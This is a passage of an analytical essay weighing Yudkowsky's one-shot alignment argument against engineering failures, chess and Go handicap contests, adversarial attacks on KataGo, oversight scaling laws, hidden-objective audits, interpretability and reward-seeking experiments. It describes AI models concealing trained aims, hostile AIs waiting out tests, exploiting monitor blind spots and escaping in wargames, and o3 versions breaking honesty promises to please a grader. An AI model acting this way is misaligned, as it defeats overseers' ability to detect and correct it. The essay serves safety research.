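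An inexact test would have been enough to reveal the risk, though Yudkowsky is right that no test on Earth would have exactly reproduced those eleven months. After the loss, JPL tested identical valves on the ground for no more than about 300 hours, less than 4 percent of the length of the flight. The results suggested that one or two grams of oxidiser could have leaked through even if the valves were working normally. NASA's board considered a few tenths of a gram in the fuel line a serious concern.

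Some of the board's criticisms did not depend on hindsight, although it is much easier to choose the right test after an accident. The board said NASA had relied too much on equipment and procedures from satellites that orbited Earth, had not tested some systems adequately, and should have left the transmitter on. It also thought that a slower sequence, with data coming back at each step, might have let controllers detect and correct the fault.

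### Chernobyl

The Chernobyl reactor that exploded on 26 April 1986 was not a first try either, since reactors of its type (RBMKs) had been running for years. Yudkowsky says the design "almost worked". It had two dangerous features. If the cooling water boiled, the chain reaction could speed up, which would boil more water. The control rods, which operators inserted to stop the reaction, had sections of graphite below them. When a fully withdrawn rod began to move down, the graphite pushed water out of the lower part of the reactor and briefly strengthened the reaction there. The rods took 18 seconds to insert fully.

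The operators were running a test at low power, in conditions they had little or no experience controlling, and had withdrawn too many control rods. A computer about 50 metres away calculated the figure that would have warned them, but took 10 to 15 minutes to do it. The operators also thought the figure was mainly about keeping power even across the reactor, and did not know how much it mattered for safety. According to the timeline in Nuclear Engineering International, an operator pressed the shutdown button at 01:23:40, and alarms for a runaway rise in power went off three seconds later.

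The International Atomic Energy Agency at first mainly blamed the operators. Its later report, *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), put much more weight on the reactor's design and concluded that pressing the shutdown button may well have been decisive. Soviet engineers had discovered the problem with the rods in 1983, at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania. The chief designer told the other plants about it and promised changes, but did not make them. Many people apparently believed that the conditions in which the problem would matter could never occur, but the operators created almost exactly those conditions.

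A commenter on Yudkowsky's essay says that at least two people had separately calculated, in classified reports, how an RBMK could explode in the circumstances that occurred at Chernobyl, and that officials considered the solution too expensive. Even without those reports, the IAEA's account makes Chernobyl weak evidence for unforeseeable surprises and stronger evidence that an organisation can know about a lethal fault for three years without fixing it.

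Unlike the failure Yudkowsky fears, the disaster also left plenty of people to learn from it, and engineers modified the remaining RBMKs.

### France in 1940

From 1929 France built the Maginot Line, an expensive chain of forts along much of its eastern border. French generals expected the main German attack to come through Belgium. By Yudkowsky's account, they thought the Ardennes forest would delay an army for at least three days, and more probably a week, giving them time to bring up troops. He says they ignored war games suggesting that the Germans could get through.

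The Maginot Line ended 20 kilometres east of Sedan, on the far side of the Ardennes forest. Weapons and Warfare's *Neglecting the Sedan Sector* says that the French army assigned only one division to the sector, not one of its best. Three days before the offensive, the general commanding the area said he did not believe the Germans would ever consider attacking there. The French had some reason to expect an attack elsewhere. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Fall of France* notes that the first three drafts of the German plan put the main attack through Belgium.

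The Germans then changed their plan and crossed the river at Sedan. Between 13 and 20 May they advanced about 150 miles, according to TheCollector's *Why Did the Maginot Line Fail to Stop the 1940 Invasion*. Even when French commanders realised where the main attack was, they misjudged where it was heading. Weapons and Warfare's *The Sedan sector in detail* compares this with 1914, when France's strategic mistake was just as disastrous but its army had time to recover.

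Some commenters objected that the Line did what its builders wanted by pushing the attack north into Belgium, where the best Allied troops were waiting. This doesn't affect Yudkowsky's point, because France needed its whole plan to work. A better objection is that Germany also had only one attempt and won, so having a single attempt doesn't by itself make failure likely.

Another commenter asked whether an AI trying to take over would face the same difficulty. It would to some extent, because it could not fully rehearse a war against humanity. But it could choose when to begin, and if it failed, people might build another AI that tried again. France was also luckier than humanity might be, because its allies kept fighting and helped liberate it four years later.

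### Why Apollo 11 worked

Barak complains in *A non-review of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* that the book describes accidents with reactors and spacecraft but never mentions the reactors that worked or the spacecraft that returned safely. This criticism is fair if the accidents are meant to show how often such projects fail, because nobody can calculate a failure rate from the failures alone.

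Apollo 11 landed two people on the Moon in July 1969, on the first attempt. NASA had already rehearsed almost every other part of the mission. Apollo 8 had taken a crew around the Moon, Apollo 9 had tested the landing craft in orbit around Earth, and Apollo 10 had flown it to within about 15 kilometres of the Moon's surface. Robotic landers had shown that the ground would support a spacecraft. Engineers also understood the relevant physics well enough to calculate how the craft should behave in the part they had not rehearsed.

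People could intervene when something went wrong. During the descent, the landing craft's computer raised alarms because it was overloaded. Controllers knew the landing could continue, partly because they had mistakenly called off a simulated landing over a similar alarm earlier that month. Neil Armstrong then took over the steering to avoid a field of boulders.

Three astronauts died during NASA's preparation, when a fire broke out in a rehearsal on the launch pad in January 1967. NASA redesigned the spacecraft before anyone flew in it.

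AI developers can copy part of this approach by giving each new model a little more responsibility than the last, but they don't have an equally good theory of what their models will do next. They may also learn less from rehearsals, because the Moon's gravity was the same for Apollo 10 as for Apollo 11, while a hostile AI would have a reason to behave well until the rehearsals were over. Armstrong could also take control from a computer that wouldn't try to stop him. Apollo is therefore a much better model for AIs that people can still overrule than for a superintelligence.

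First flights of new rockets give a rough idea of how often well-understood engineering works the first time. Of the five large American, European and Japanese rockets that first flew between the start of 2023 and January 2025, Vulcan, Ariane 6 and New Glenn reached orbit, while Starship and Japan's H3 did not. That is a 60 percent success rate, but with so few flights the long-run rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent.

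The failure rate on first attempts also depends on how hard the builders try to avoid failure. SpaceX was willing to lose early Starships and learn from them. NASA put two astronauts on the first flight of the Space Shuttle in 1981, and they returned safely. But the first Ariane 5 destroyed itself within a minute of launch in 1996, because it reused guidance software from Ariane 4 that could not handle the new rocket's higher horizontal speed.

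We can't use these figures to estimate the chance of aligning a superintelligence. A 95 percent chance of success would be excellent for a new rocket, but terrible for a superintelligence if failure meant killing everyone. Barak accepts that focusing on failures would make sense if there were a single threshold beyond which everything was lost, but he doubts there is one.

### When problems grow faster than people can correct them

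One commenter on *Irretrievability* suggested dropping the language of single attempts and treating the cases as problems in control theory, the study of how to keep a system on course by measuring and correcting its errors. A system is lost when it goes off course faster than its controllers can bring it back.

On this reading, Viking's controllers could no longer correct it once its antenna turned away. Mars Observer's controllers couldn't see the leak. France underestimated how fast the Germans would move and overestimated how fast its own army could respond. Chernobyl also fits, because the power was already running away after three seconds and the control rods needed 18 seconds.

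The time left to stop a growing problem depends on how fast it grows and how long it stays hidden. Suppose that a problem keeps doubling in size, and that overseers notice it at 1 percent of the size at which it becomes fatal. It will reach that size after about 6.6 more doublings, which take 6.6 days if it doubles every day and 6.6 hours if it doubles every hour. A team that needs three days to respond would have enough time only in the first case.

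Now suppose the problem stays hidden until it is half the fatal size. Only one doubling remains, so the same team can succeed only if that doubling takes more than three days. If the team had seen the problem at 1 percent of the fatal size, it could have coped with doublings as short as 11 hours. Late detection therefore hurts the team's chances as much as making the problem grow almost seven times faster.

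Gradual progress therefore helps only if people can correct problems fast enough to keep up with it. Barak hopes AI tools will make this possible. The commenter thinks a superintelligence could act faster than people can respond, hide what it is doing, and interfere with their ability to correct it.

The calculation does leave out an important factor, which is whether the danger comes from an intelligent opponent. Unlike a leaking valve, a German general or a hostile AI might wait to act until nobody is looking. France is the only one of Yudkowsky's four cases that involved such an opponent, and the only one in which the danger changed course before the defenders could prepare for it.

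### Newtonian mechanics at high speeds

The online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* illustrates its comparison with Newtonian mechanics with a story in which aliens offer Earth great wealth for making a delivery to another star at close to the speed of light, but will destroy Earth if the delivery fails. Scientists who had just discovered Newton's laws would have overwhelming evidence for them, yet a regulator would have to refuse permission because the laws' prediction of Mercury's orbit is slightly wrong.

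The size of the error at different speeds shows why the scientists would be so confident. Newton's formula for the energy of a moving object is ½*mv*², where *m* is its mass and *v* its speed. Einstein's theory of relativity gives the correct formula, (*γ* − 1)*mc*², where *c* is the speed of light and *γ* is 1/√(1 − *v*²/*c*²).

| Speed | Energy needed compared with Newton's prediction |
|---|---|
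| Earth's speed around the Sun | Higher by less than one part in 100 million |
| 10 percent of the speed of light | 0.8 percent higher |
| 50 percent of the speed of light | 24 percent higher |
| 90 percent of the speed of light | 3.2 times as high |

The error grows smoothly with speed, so scientists who could send one probe at 10 percent of the speed of light and then another at 50 percent would discover their mistake before risking the planet. The story depends on them having to go straight from ordinary speeds to nearly the speed of light. Barak would say that AI developers don't have to make such a jump, because they will build many intermediate systems.

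That reply is good for faults that grow with ability, but weaker for a hostile AI that is waiting for its chance, because the fault might not show up in any intermediate test and then appear in full in the last one.

The example also shows that people can sometimes be right about conditions in places they have never visited. Einstein worked out his theory without sending anything to another star, and scientists then tested it with precise measurements within the solar system. Mudgway reports that radio signals from the Viking spacecraft, including the landers, confirmed one of its predictions about the Sun's gravity to within an estimated 0.1 percent. Nobody has a comparably accurate theory of AI minds.

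Even with good physics, people can misjudge a much smaller step. As Nielsen (2026) recounts in *Which Future?*, the designers of the American hydrogen bomb tested at Bikini Atoll in 1954 expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15. They had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would add little to the explosion. The fallout killed people and exposed more than a thousand to serious radiation, but the designers survived to correct their calculations.

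### From spacecraft to AI

The historical cases show that people sometimes face the type of problem Yudkowsky describes. They have to act before they can test a plan in the conditions that matter, and a mistake can destroy their means of correcting it. The cases can't show how hard the problem is for AI. One commenter observed that the essay argues only that AI safety could be extremely difficult, a much weaker claim than Yudkowsky's actual view. Another replied that he gives his reasons for the stronger view elsewhere.

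To illustrate how little developers understand their models, Yudkowsky imagines someone asking an aerospace engineer to make a highly contagious virus that stops people from ageing, using the methods that work for space probes. The engineer would refuse, because those methods start with a design that should work according to known science, and nobody has such a design for the virus. Yudkowsky thinks nobody has one for a safe superintelligence either.

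If Yudkowsky is right, being as careful as NASA would mainly help developers realise that they should not go ahead. The record is more encouraging if current alignment methods are closer to a sound design with undiscovered faults, because better checking could have prevented the loss of Viking 1, and acting on what engineers already knew might have prevented Chernobyl.

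## Measured contests between stronger and weaker players

A game player's advantage in skill can be measured, unlike the advantage Germany's generals had over France's in 1940. Players meet many times under the same rules, and the stronger one can start with fewer pieces, so the results show how much skill affects the outcome and how big a head start can offset it. These results partially test the claim that a much smarter system could defeat every countermeasure.

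### What a rating gap means

Chess players measure skill with Elo ratings, named after the physicist Arpad Elo. If the stronger player's rating is higher by *D* points, the weaker player's expected score per game is

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half. With a gap of 400 points, *E* is 1/11, or about 9 percent. With a gap of 800 points it is 1/101, or about 1 percent. Each further 400 points makes the odds against the weaker player ten times longer.

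A rating only summarises past results in one game. At tic-tac-toe, a genius and an ordinary adult would have the same rating. Nobody knows how much advantage extra intelligence gives in the real world, so the formula can't be used for a conflict between people and a superintelligence.

### Chess with missing pieces

*When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?*, by the blogger titotal, describes playing Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs. titotal is an amateur rated roughly 1100, and Stockfish is rated about 3549. The Elo formula gives such a player about one chance in 1.3 million of winning. But titotal won nine games out of ten when Stockfish started without its queen, and about half when it started without its two bishops.

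The amateur, titotal, exchanged pieces whenever possible. By the usual point values, titotal began with 39 points of material against 30, an advantage of 30 percent. After both sides had exchanged all their bishops and knights, the score would be 27 to 18, an advantage of 50 percent, and Stockfish would have fewer pieces to set traps with.

An extra rook helped much less. titotal needed about 50 games to get one win, because a rook starts in the corner and usually matters only late in the game. By then Stockfish had normally won back most of the material difference.

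titotal concludes that there is always some imbalance of resources too large for intelligence to overcome. Commenters on LessWrong, where the essay also appeared as *When do brains beat brawn in chess*, objected that Stockfish was the wrong opponent. It chooses moves on the assumption that the other player will reply perfectly, so it doesn't gamble on a trap that only a weak player would fall into.

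Enthusiasts have since adapted another very strong program, Leela Chess Zero, to play with a handicap. Their versions avoid even exchanges and keep the position complicated. Larry Kaufman, a grandmaster who runs them on his home computers, has published the results of their games against some of the world's best players, including Hikaru Nakamura.

| What Leela gave up | Opponent | Time per player | Leela's result |
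|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Nakamura | Blitz (a few minutes) | Won 14–2 |
| Rook | Nakamura | 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | Won 9.5–4.5 |
| Queen | Nakamura | Bullet (even faster than blitz) | Drew the match |
| Rook | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | Mostly 3 minutes, plus 2 seconds a move | 39 wins, 11 draws, 9 losses |
| Rook | Club players and masters in Jerusalem | 90 minutes, plus 30 seconds a move | 18 wins, 8 draws, 5 losses |
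| Queen, in return for a knight | Grandmaster Jeffery Xiong | 3 minutes, plus 1 second a move | Lost 14–20 |

Kaufman (2025), in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela*, reports that Nakamura had expected a rook to make more of a difference than a knight and was surprised to lose. A person now needs to be almost as good as an international master, the title below grandmaster, to break even against Leela in blitz at queen odds, according to Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025). titotal, a far weaker player, found Stockfish easy to beat with the same advantage. The comparison isn't exact, since titotal probably had more time to think, but it suggests that the head start people need depends heavily on whether the stronger side has learned to exploit human mistakes.

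Thinking time also matters a great deal. In Jerusalem, Leela scored 71 percent against opponents with an average rating of 2166. The Elo formula implies that Leela played about 155 points above them, at 2321. Against the top grandmasters in blitz, Leela scored 75 percent, which implies a rating of 2909. Leela moved at blitz speed in both, so the difference of almost 600 points mostly reflects how much better people play when they have longer to think. Between two equal players, a 600-point drop for one would cut that player's expected score from 50 percent to about 3 percent.

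Even with that extra time, nobody in Jerusalem won a game at rook odds with a Stockfish-measured accuracy below 97 percent, and some players lost with more than 90 percent. Stronger players can do better. *GM Joel Benjamin vs Leela Knight Odds Classical match* records that grandmaster Joel Benjamin won a slow match in which Leela gave up a knight. Kaufman now estimates that at slow time limits a strong grandmaster would have an even match at knight odds, and an international master at rook odds.

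A head start also helps skilled players more than weak ones. titotal quotes an older estimate by Kaufman that an extra knight is worth about 1,000 rating points to an international master, about 600 to a good club player, and perhaps 50 to an average eight-year-old, because the child will soon lose a piece anyway.

### Is humanity's head start like an extra queen?

In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the armies, factories and power stations, which could be a far bigger advantage than an extra queen in chess. titotal writes, "It's somewhat hard to outthink a missile headed for your server farm".

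But a chess player can see the whole board and knows that the game has started. A hostile AI could stay hidden, make allies and collect resources until the head start was much smaller. One of titotal's readers pointed out that finding the AI early enough to use the missile is itself a contest of intelligence. Chess players also take turns, so a fast player has to wait for a slow one. In a real conflict, an AI could act many times while its overseers were deciding what to do, and they might not have the thinking time that was worth almost 600 points in chess.

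A chess player also controls all of their own pieces, while humanity's resources belong to rival governments and companies, which might not use them together or in time. Some of those resources could be like titotal's extra rook, which was valuable but stuck in the corner while the game was decided.

The chess results therefore support titotal's general point that resources can beat skill, even when the gap in skill is enormous. They don't show how large an advantage humanity would need, but they suggest some ways to use it better, such as keeping the conflict simple and slow.

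### The Go program that amateurs could beat

A weaker player can also win without a resource advantage. In 2022 KataGo was the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, and it was much better than any professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained another program solely to beat KataGo (*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, 2022). Their program won more than 97 percent of its games against KataGo running at superhuman settings, but lost to human amateurs.

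It won by getting KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then capturing the ring. For most of the game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent, and it often detected the danger only one move before the capture. Letting KataGo search much further ahead helped but did not fix the weakness. It still lost 72 percent of 50 sampled games when it examined ten million positions before each move, which could take more than an hour.

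Elo ratings cannot describe these results because they place every player on a single scale of skill. Under the Elo formula, a player who scores 97 percent against KataGo should be rated about 600 points higher, but that player loses to amateurs, whom KataGo would easily beat. Being better at Go in general therefore did not guarantee victory over every weaker opponent.

People could also use the trick. One member of the team, a Go expert, learned it from records of the games and won more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without a computer's help. The expert also won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. In the LessWrong discussion of titotal's essay, one commenter estimated that KataGo can normally give the best human players three or four stones and have an even game. Other people later beat several other leading Go programs with the same trick.

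The discovery required unusually favourable conditions. The attackers could train their program against KataGo for as long as they liked, and losing used only computing time. KataGo did not learn from the games. The attackers could also feed any position into its network and see the output. Training the attacking program took about 14 percent as much computation as training KataGo.

Developers have some of the same advantages over their own AI models that KataGo's attackers had. They can keep a frozen copy, restart it after every test and try thousands of approaches. However, KataGo played the same way in practice as in a game that counted. A hostile model might behave differently if it suspected a test, and one that kept learning might lose the weakness before anyone needed to use it. The attackers also knew exactly what winning meant. Overseers would have to find a weakness that let them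 stop the system, and a model can make foolish mistakes that don't help them do that.

Practising against one system helps somewhat against others. The program that beat KataGo also won 6.1 percent of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5 percent against ELF OpenGo, two other superhuman Go programs it had not trained against. Those rates are low, but better than one would expect from a player that loses to amateurs.

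### Repairing the weakness

KataGo's developers tried to fix the fault by starting a small share of its training games from positions like those in the attack, which worked against the original attacker. Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the repaired program in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024). One won 91 percent of its games with a different trick, though it did less well when KataGo searched further ahead. Another used a variation on the ring and won 56 percent of its games against a May 2024 version of KataGo, even with KataGo's search set very high.

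Tseng and colleagues also ran a nine-round arms race, training an attacker and then a defender in each round. The final defender beat nearly all the earlier attackers, but the last attacker won 42 percent of games against it at the same high setting. A new attacker, trained with less than 5 percent of the defender's computation, won 81 percent of games when the defender searched little, but 4 percent when the defender searched eight times as much. They then built a Go program with a different type of neural network to test whether the usual type caused the weakness. It lost 78 percent of its games to a retrained attacker.

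Developers could easily protect a program against any attack they had already seen. The repairs also made new attacks harder to develop, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a much larger collection of attacks might eventually work. But none of the programs became as hard to fool as a person, who can learn to avoid the ring after a short explanation.

That is encouraging for anyone hoping to find weaknesses in a superhuman AI, but it is also a reason to worry about relying on AI to guard it. A detector or supervising model is also a trained system with blind spots, and a hostile model that could test it repeatedly could find them, as the attackers did with KataGo.

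### Weaker AIs watching stronger ones

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured contests closer to the one Yudkowsky has in mind. They had language models play four games in which an overseer tries to catch or stop an opponent. As a measure of general ability, they used each model's Elo score on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They then used the game results to rate each model separately as an overseer and as an opponent, and fitted lines showing how those ratings rose with general ability.

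They used these lines to estimate how often overseers would succeed against a system 400 points above them in general ability. At that gap, people would prefer the stronger model's answers about 91 percent of the time.

| Game | The overseer's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which of two AI debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the secret enemy in a group of players | 13.5% |
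| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden fault in a computer program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep an AI from escaping in a simulated company | 9.4% |

A judge who guessed in Debate would be right half the time, which makes its figure look much better than the others. The other three are not far above the 9 percent that the plain Elo formula gives for a gap of 400 points. The rates fall further as the gap widens.

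These are already the best results that oversight in stages can achieve. In "nested" oversight, a trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which then becomes trusted and checks the next. Every stage has to succeed, so the chances multiply. Suppose that models of equal general ability are equally good at both roles, and that each extra point of general ability adds a point to both. One step across a 400-point gap then succeeds 9 percent of the time. Two 200-point steps each succeed 24 percent of the time, so both succeed only 6 percent of the time.

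Now suppose the rules favour the overseer, so that its rating in the game would be 400 points higher than that of an opponent with equal general ability. A single step succeeds 50 percent of the time. With two steps, the overseer has a 200-point advantage in each, and both succeed about 58 percent of the time. Adding a step helps here, but mainly because the game already favoured the overseer. Engels and colleagues therefore recommend looking for forms of oversight that favour the overseer from the start and reward extra ability more in the overseer than in the opponent. They found that extra ability helped the overseer more in Mafia, Debate and Wargames, but helped the opponent more in Backdoor Code.

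The estimates are rough. The researchers told the models to act as opponents, so the games did not test a system with hostile aims of its own. Another model decided who won each wargame. The researchers simulated only single steps of oversight and calculated the results of several steps by assuming the steps were independent. Success varied greatly with the task, and the percentages are better evidence of that than of how often real overseers would fail.

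### What a match leaves out

None of these contests let a player talk the other side into giving up. Yudkowsky tried to test this kind of persuasion in 2002 by playing an AI that had to convince a human gatekeeper to release it. According to *AI-box experiment*, he won both games that year, then won one and lost two later games for larger stakes. The players agreed to publish only the outcomes, so nobody else can check how he won or whether the same approach would work on real overseers.

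Fixed rules also protect the weaker player. Leela can't take back its missing queen between moves, switch off its opponent's clock or start a second game that the opponent doesn't know about. If overseers could impose equally strict limits on an AI, the contest would be much more like chess. But if the AI found a way around those limits, the results measured in chess would no longer apply.

People in these experiments could also lose and try again. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a victory by Xiong, who lost more games than he won on his first day. He said that earlier practice against Leela at full queen odds had helped a lot. titotal had dozens of defeats to learn from before winning at rook odds. If only their first games had counted, both would have looked much weaker.

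A chess player who lost only one game in a hundred would be a champion, but that loss rate could be too high for overseers, who might not survive their first loss. Even a small risk compounds when taken repeatedly. If overseers run a 1 percent risk of permanently losing control every month, a formula from Engels and colleagues gives them a less than 50 percent chance of still being in control after 69 months, or a little under six years.

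## Experiments on finding and repairing bad aims in AI models

Some experiments come closer to a developer's real problem than the oversight games, in which nobody had to find an aim that a model had picked up in training. Researchers train an aim into a model and challenge people to find it, or they study aims that ordinary training produces and try to change them. These experiments bear on both steps that Yudkowsky doubts, finding a bad aim and repairing it so that the repair lasts.

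All the models in these experiments come from Before, so the results can show that a method works on present models, and sometimes that it still works on a larger model or in an unfamiliar situation. They can't show directly that it would work After.

### Finding an aim that researchers planted

Amodei's example of teams searching for a planted fault comes from *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), by Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave a model the aim of getting high scores from its reward model, the automatic scorer that developers use in training, even when this made its answers worse for users. They first trained it on invented documents describing the scorer's supposed quirks, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. Then they trained it to act on some of those quirks and to conceal why. The model also began to act on quirks it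 had only read about, so it had learned something more general than a list of habits.

Four teams who did not know the aim then investigated the model. Three could examine its internal numbers and training data, and all three found the aim. The fourth had only an ordinary customer's access and failed, according to the newsletter *AI Safety at the Frontier* (2025). A developer auditing its own model would have the same access as the successful teams, but a government checking another country's models might not, unless an agreement provided for it.

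Marks and colleagues afterwards compared eight auditing techniques, this time knowing the model's hidden aim. Searching the training data worked well, and so did a sparse autoencoder, a second model that breaks a model's internal activity into separate features that people can try to label. Keyword searches worked only for someone who already knew what to look for. Having the model play a character other than its usual assistant was also promising, because the model had the same knowledge in that role but was less likely to hide it.

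The test was artificial in ways that made it both harder and easier. The researchers had taught the model to hide its aim, which ordinary training might not do. But the invented documents left clear evidence in the training data, whereas a real aim might come from many small influences that no search would pick out.

*AuditBench* (2026), a successor, suggests that the way a behaviour is planted affects how easy it is to find. It is a collection of 56 models for testing auditing methods, covering 14 hidden behaviours, two ways of planting them and two levels of training against discovery. An AI agent questions each model over several turns, using tools the researchers provide, and then guesses the planted behaviour. Models that had learned the behaviour from invented documents were the easiest to audit. Most tools, including interpretability tools, helped with these models.

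The agent did best overall with tools that question a model without looking at its internal activity. This is encouraging for outside auditors, although customer access was not enough for the fourth team in the earlier test. The results may differ because the tasks did, as a behaviour may be easier to notice than the aim behind it. An agent with well-designed tools can also ask far more questions than a few people can.

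The agent knew that somebody had planted a behaviour and had to identify it. An auditor of an ordinary new model doesn't know whether there is anything to find, and so has to decide when to stop looking. These models also hid only as well as they had been trained to, so the audits don't show how capable a schemer would have to be to hide reliably.

### How much of a model can people read?

In item 25 of *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky calls the numbers that make up a model "giant inscrutable matrices". In 2022 this was close to the standard view among interpretability researchers. A model contains many small computing units called neurons, each of which produces a number when the model processes an input. Researchers kept finding neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, such as one in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

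The usual explanation was "superposition", the theory that a network that runs out of neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. On that theory, people have to separate the concepts before they can study the network. Sparse autoencoders are an attempt to do that.

Nick Cammarata, who helped find some of the early evidence for superposition, now thinks he and others misread it. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (October 2026), he argued that the confusion in the early image model came mostly from faults in its design and from weak tools. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer had made sense to researchers. After ordinary improvements to the model's design, without changing its size or training data, at least 99 percent of them made sense.

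The change in language models is nearly as large. In 2023 an automated project that Cammarata started at OpenAI could explain only about 1.7 percent of neurons, even by its most generous measure. Cammarata's company, Goodfire, has now examined Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, treating each neuron's positive and negative responses separately. It estimates that roughly 90 percent of these responses have one main job and about 7 percent have two related jobs, while 2 to 4 percent remain unexplained. Many neurons that seem to mix unrelated jobs can be explained by how they developed. One began by detecting the letters "iy", came to detect "diy", and then responded to "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy".

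Cammarata warns against relying on the 90 percent figure, because it depends on what counts as one job and on how many weak responses a researcher includes. But other groups have reached similar conclusions using different methods. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that a neuron-based description can be as compact as one that uses sparse autoencoders. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, published by Anthropic, examined both what activates each neuron and what it adds to a model's output. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in at most about 1 percent of sampled cases. One neuron, for example, adds the name "John" both for the author of the fourth Gospel and for a password-cracking program called John the Ripper.

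Goodfire's more technical paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), tested whether short descriptions of neurons can be used to predict which text activates them. Given a neuron's description, another model distinguished passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95 percent accuracy. When the researchers silenced the weakest 92 percent of neuron responses in the parts of the model they studied, the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts text, rose by only 2.9 percent.

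That figure is an average over a lot of text. A hidden aim might affect a model's output only in rare situations, so discarding responses important to that aim might barely change the average. The figure also comes from a single model. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, inneratom-ai (2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models had to keep for each token (a word or part of a word) to limit the rise in their loss to the same 2.9 percent.

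| Model family | Range of sizes, in parameters | Neurons needed per token |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 billion to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 |
| OLMo | 1 billion to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 |
| Granite | 2 billion to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 |

Larger models needed more neurons, though a smaller share of their total. In Gemma 3, a hundredfold increase in size brought a twentyfold increase in the neurons someone would have to follow. This needn't defeat the method, because AI agents can write the descriptions, but there is more to read in the largest models, which matter most.

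Yudkowsky's remark is therefore out of date about a model's parts, since people can say what most neurons in some quite capable models do and can test whether they are right. It is still fair about the model as a whole, because knowing what each neuron responds to doesn't tell anyone what the model will do in a situation they haven't examined. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) recalls that interpretability research set out partly to anticipate dangerous behaviour, including in future models. The post adds that outsiders cannot tell whether Goodfire's techniques work on the leading companies' unpublished designs.

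Two of the leading interpretability teams have stopped treating a full explanation of how a model works as their main goal. Google DeepMind's team described its change of direction in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025). In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

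Part of the reason is that overseers can rely less on another source of information, the reasoning that models usually write out before they answer. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI has found the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Tools that inspect models' internal activity may have to improve quickly just to make up for this loss.

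Better tools would also leave item 26 standing, because Yudkowsky already assumes there that interpretability has succeeded.

### An aim that nobody planted

Planted aims are useful because researchers already know what they are, but a developer also needs to know which aims training produces by itself. Companies train their models partly by reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts many tasks, an automatic grader scores the results, and training strengthens whatever behavior scored well. The model might learn to do what its developers want, or to work out what the grader will reward and do that instead. Researchers call the second outcome reward-seeking.

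The two are hard to tell apart, because they lead to the same behaviour whenever the grader rewards the right thing. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, separated them by changing what a model believed. The team, from OpenAI and the evaluation company Apollo Research, worked in four steps:

1. They made two copies of the same model.
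2. They trained one copy on thousands of invented documents implying that the grader prefers one style of code while users prefer another. The other copy's documents reversed the two preferences.
3. They gave both copies the same programming tasks and counted how often each used the first style.
4. They subtracted one rate from the other. A model that follows users should switch styles in one direction between the copies, and a reward-seeker should switch in the opposite direction.

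Telling a model what the grader wants would work less well, because the model might not believe it or might recognise that it is being tested. Some models reacted in these ways when the researchers tried it. In one selected example, the model decided to side with users because it thought graders would reward that.

The researchers first checked the method on three models that they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. On short programming tasks, it correctly identified whom each model had been trained to please. They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of one training run, which had included no safety training. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. The results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between users, leadership and a fictional European law.

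In another experiment, with more serious content, the model had promised a supervisor to be honest but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

The first belief roughly doubled the odds of a broken promise for the early version and made them about 68 times as high for the late version. Anyone who saw only the column with the late version's 9 percent would think honesty had greatly improved.

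This is a mild, measurable form of the problem with Bob's trial as mock dictator, since the late version's good behaviour depended heavily on what it thought the grader wanted. Højmark and colleagues add that the standard remedy may fail. Developers normally correct a wrong aim by training the model on cases where that aim and the right one lead to different behaviour. A reward-seeker that correctly guesses what the grader wants will get full reward in those cases too, so training has no wrong behaviour to correct.

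The experiment doesn't show that o3 wanted power or that the version people used behaved this way. It covers mostly coding, and the trend was stronger in some tasks than in others. The result also may not hold for every model. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to repeat the experiment on Olmo 3, an open model whose makers have published versions from before and after reinforcement learning. vigji did not find the effect.

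Højmark and colleagues report that Anthropic monitored Claude Opus 4.8's internal activity and found signs of it thinking about a grader in around 5 percent of sampled training episodes, even where neither the task nor the model's written reasoning mentioned one. Nobody had planted this tendency, so finding it is a more realistic success for detection than finding a planted fondness for chocolate.

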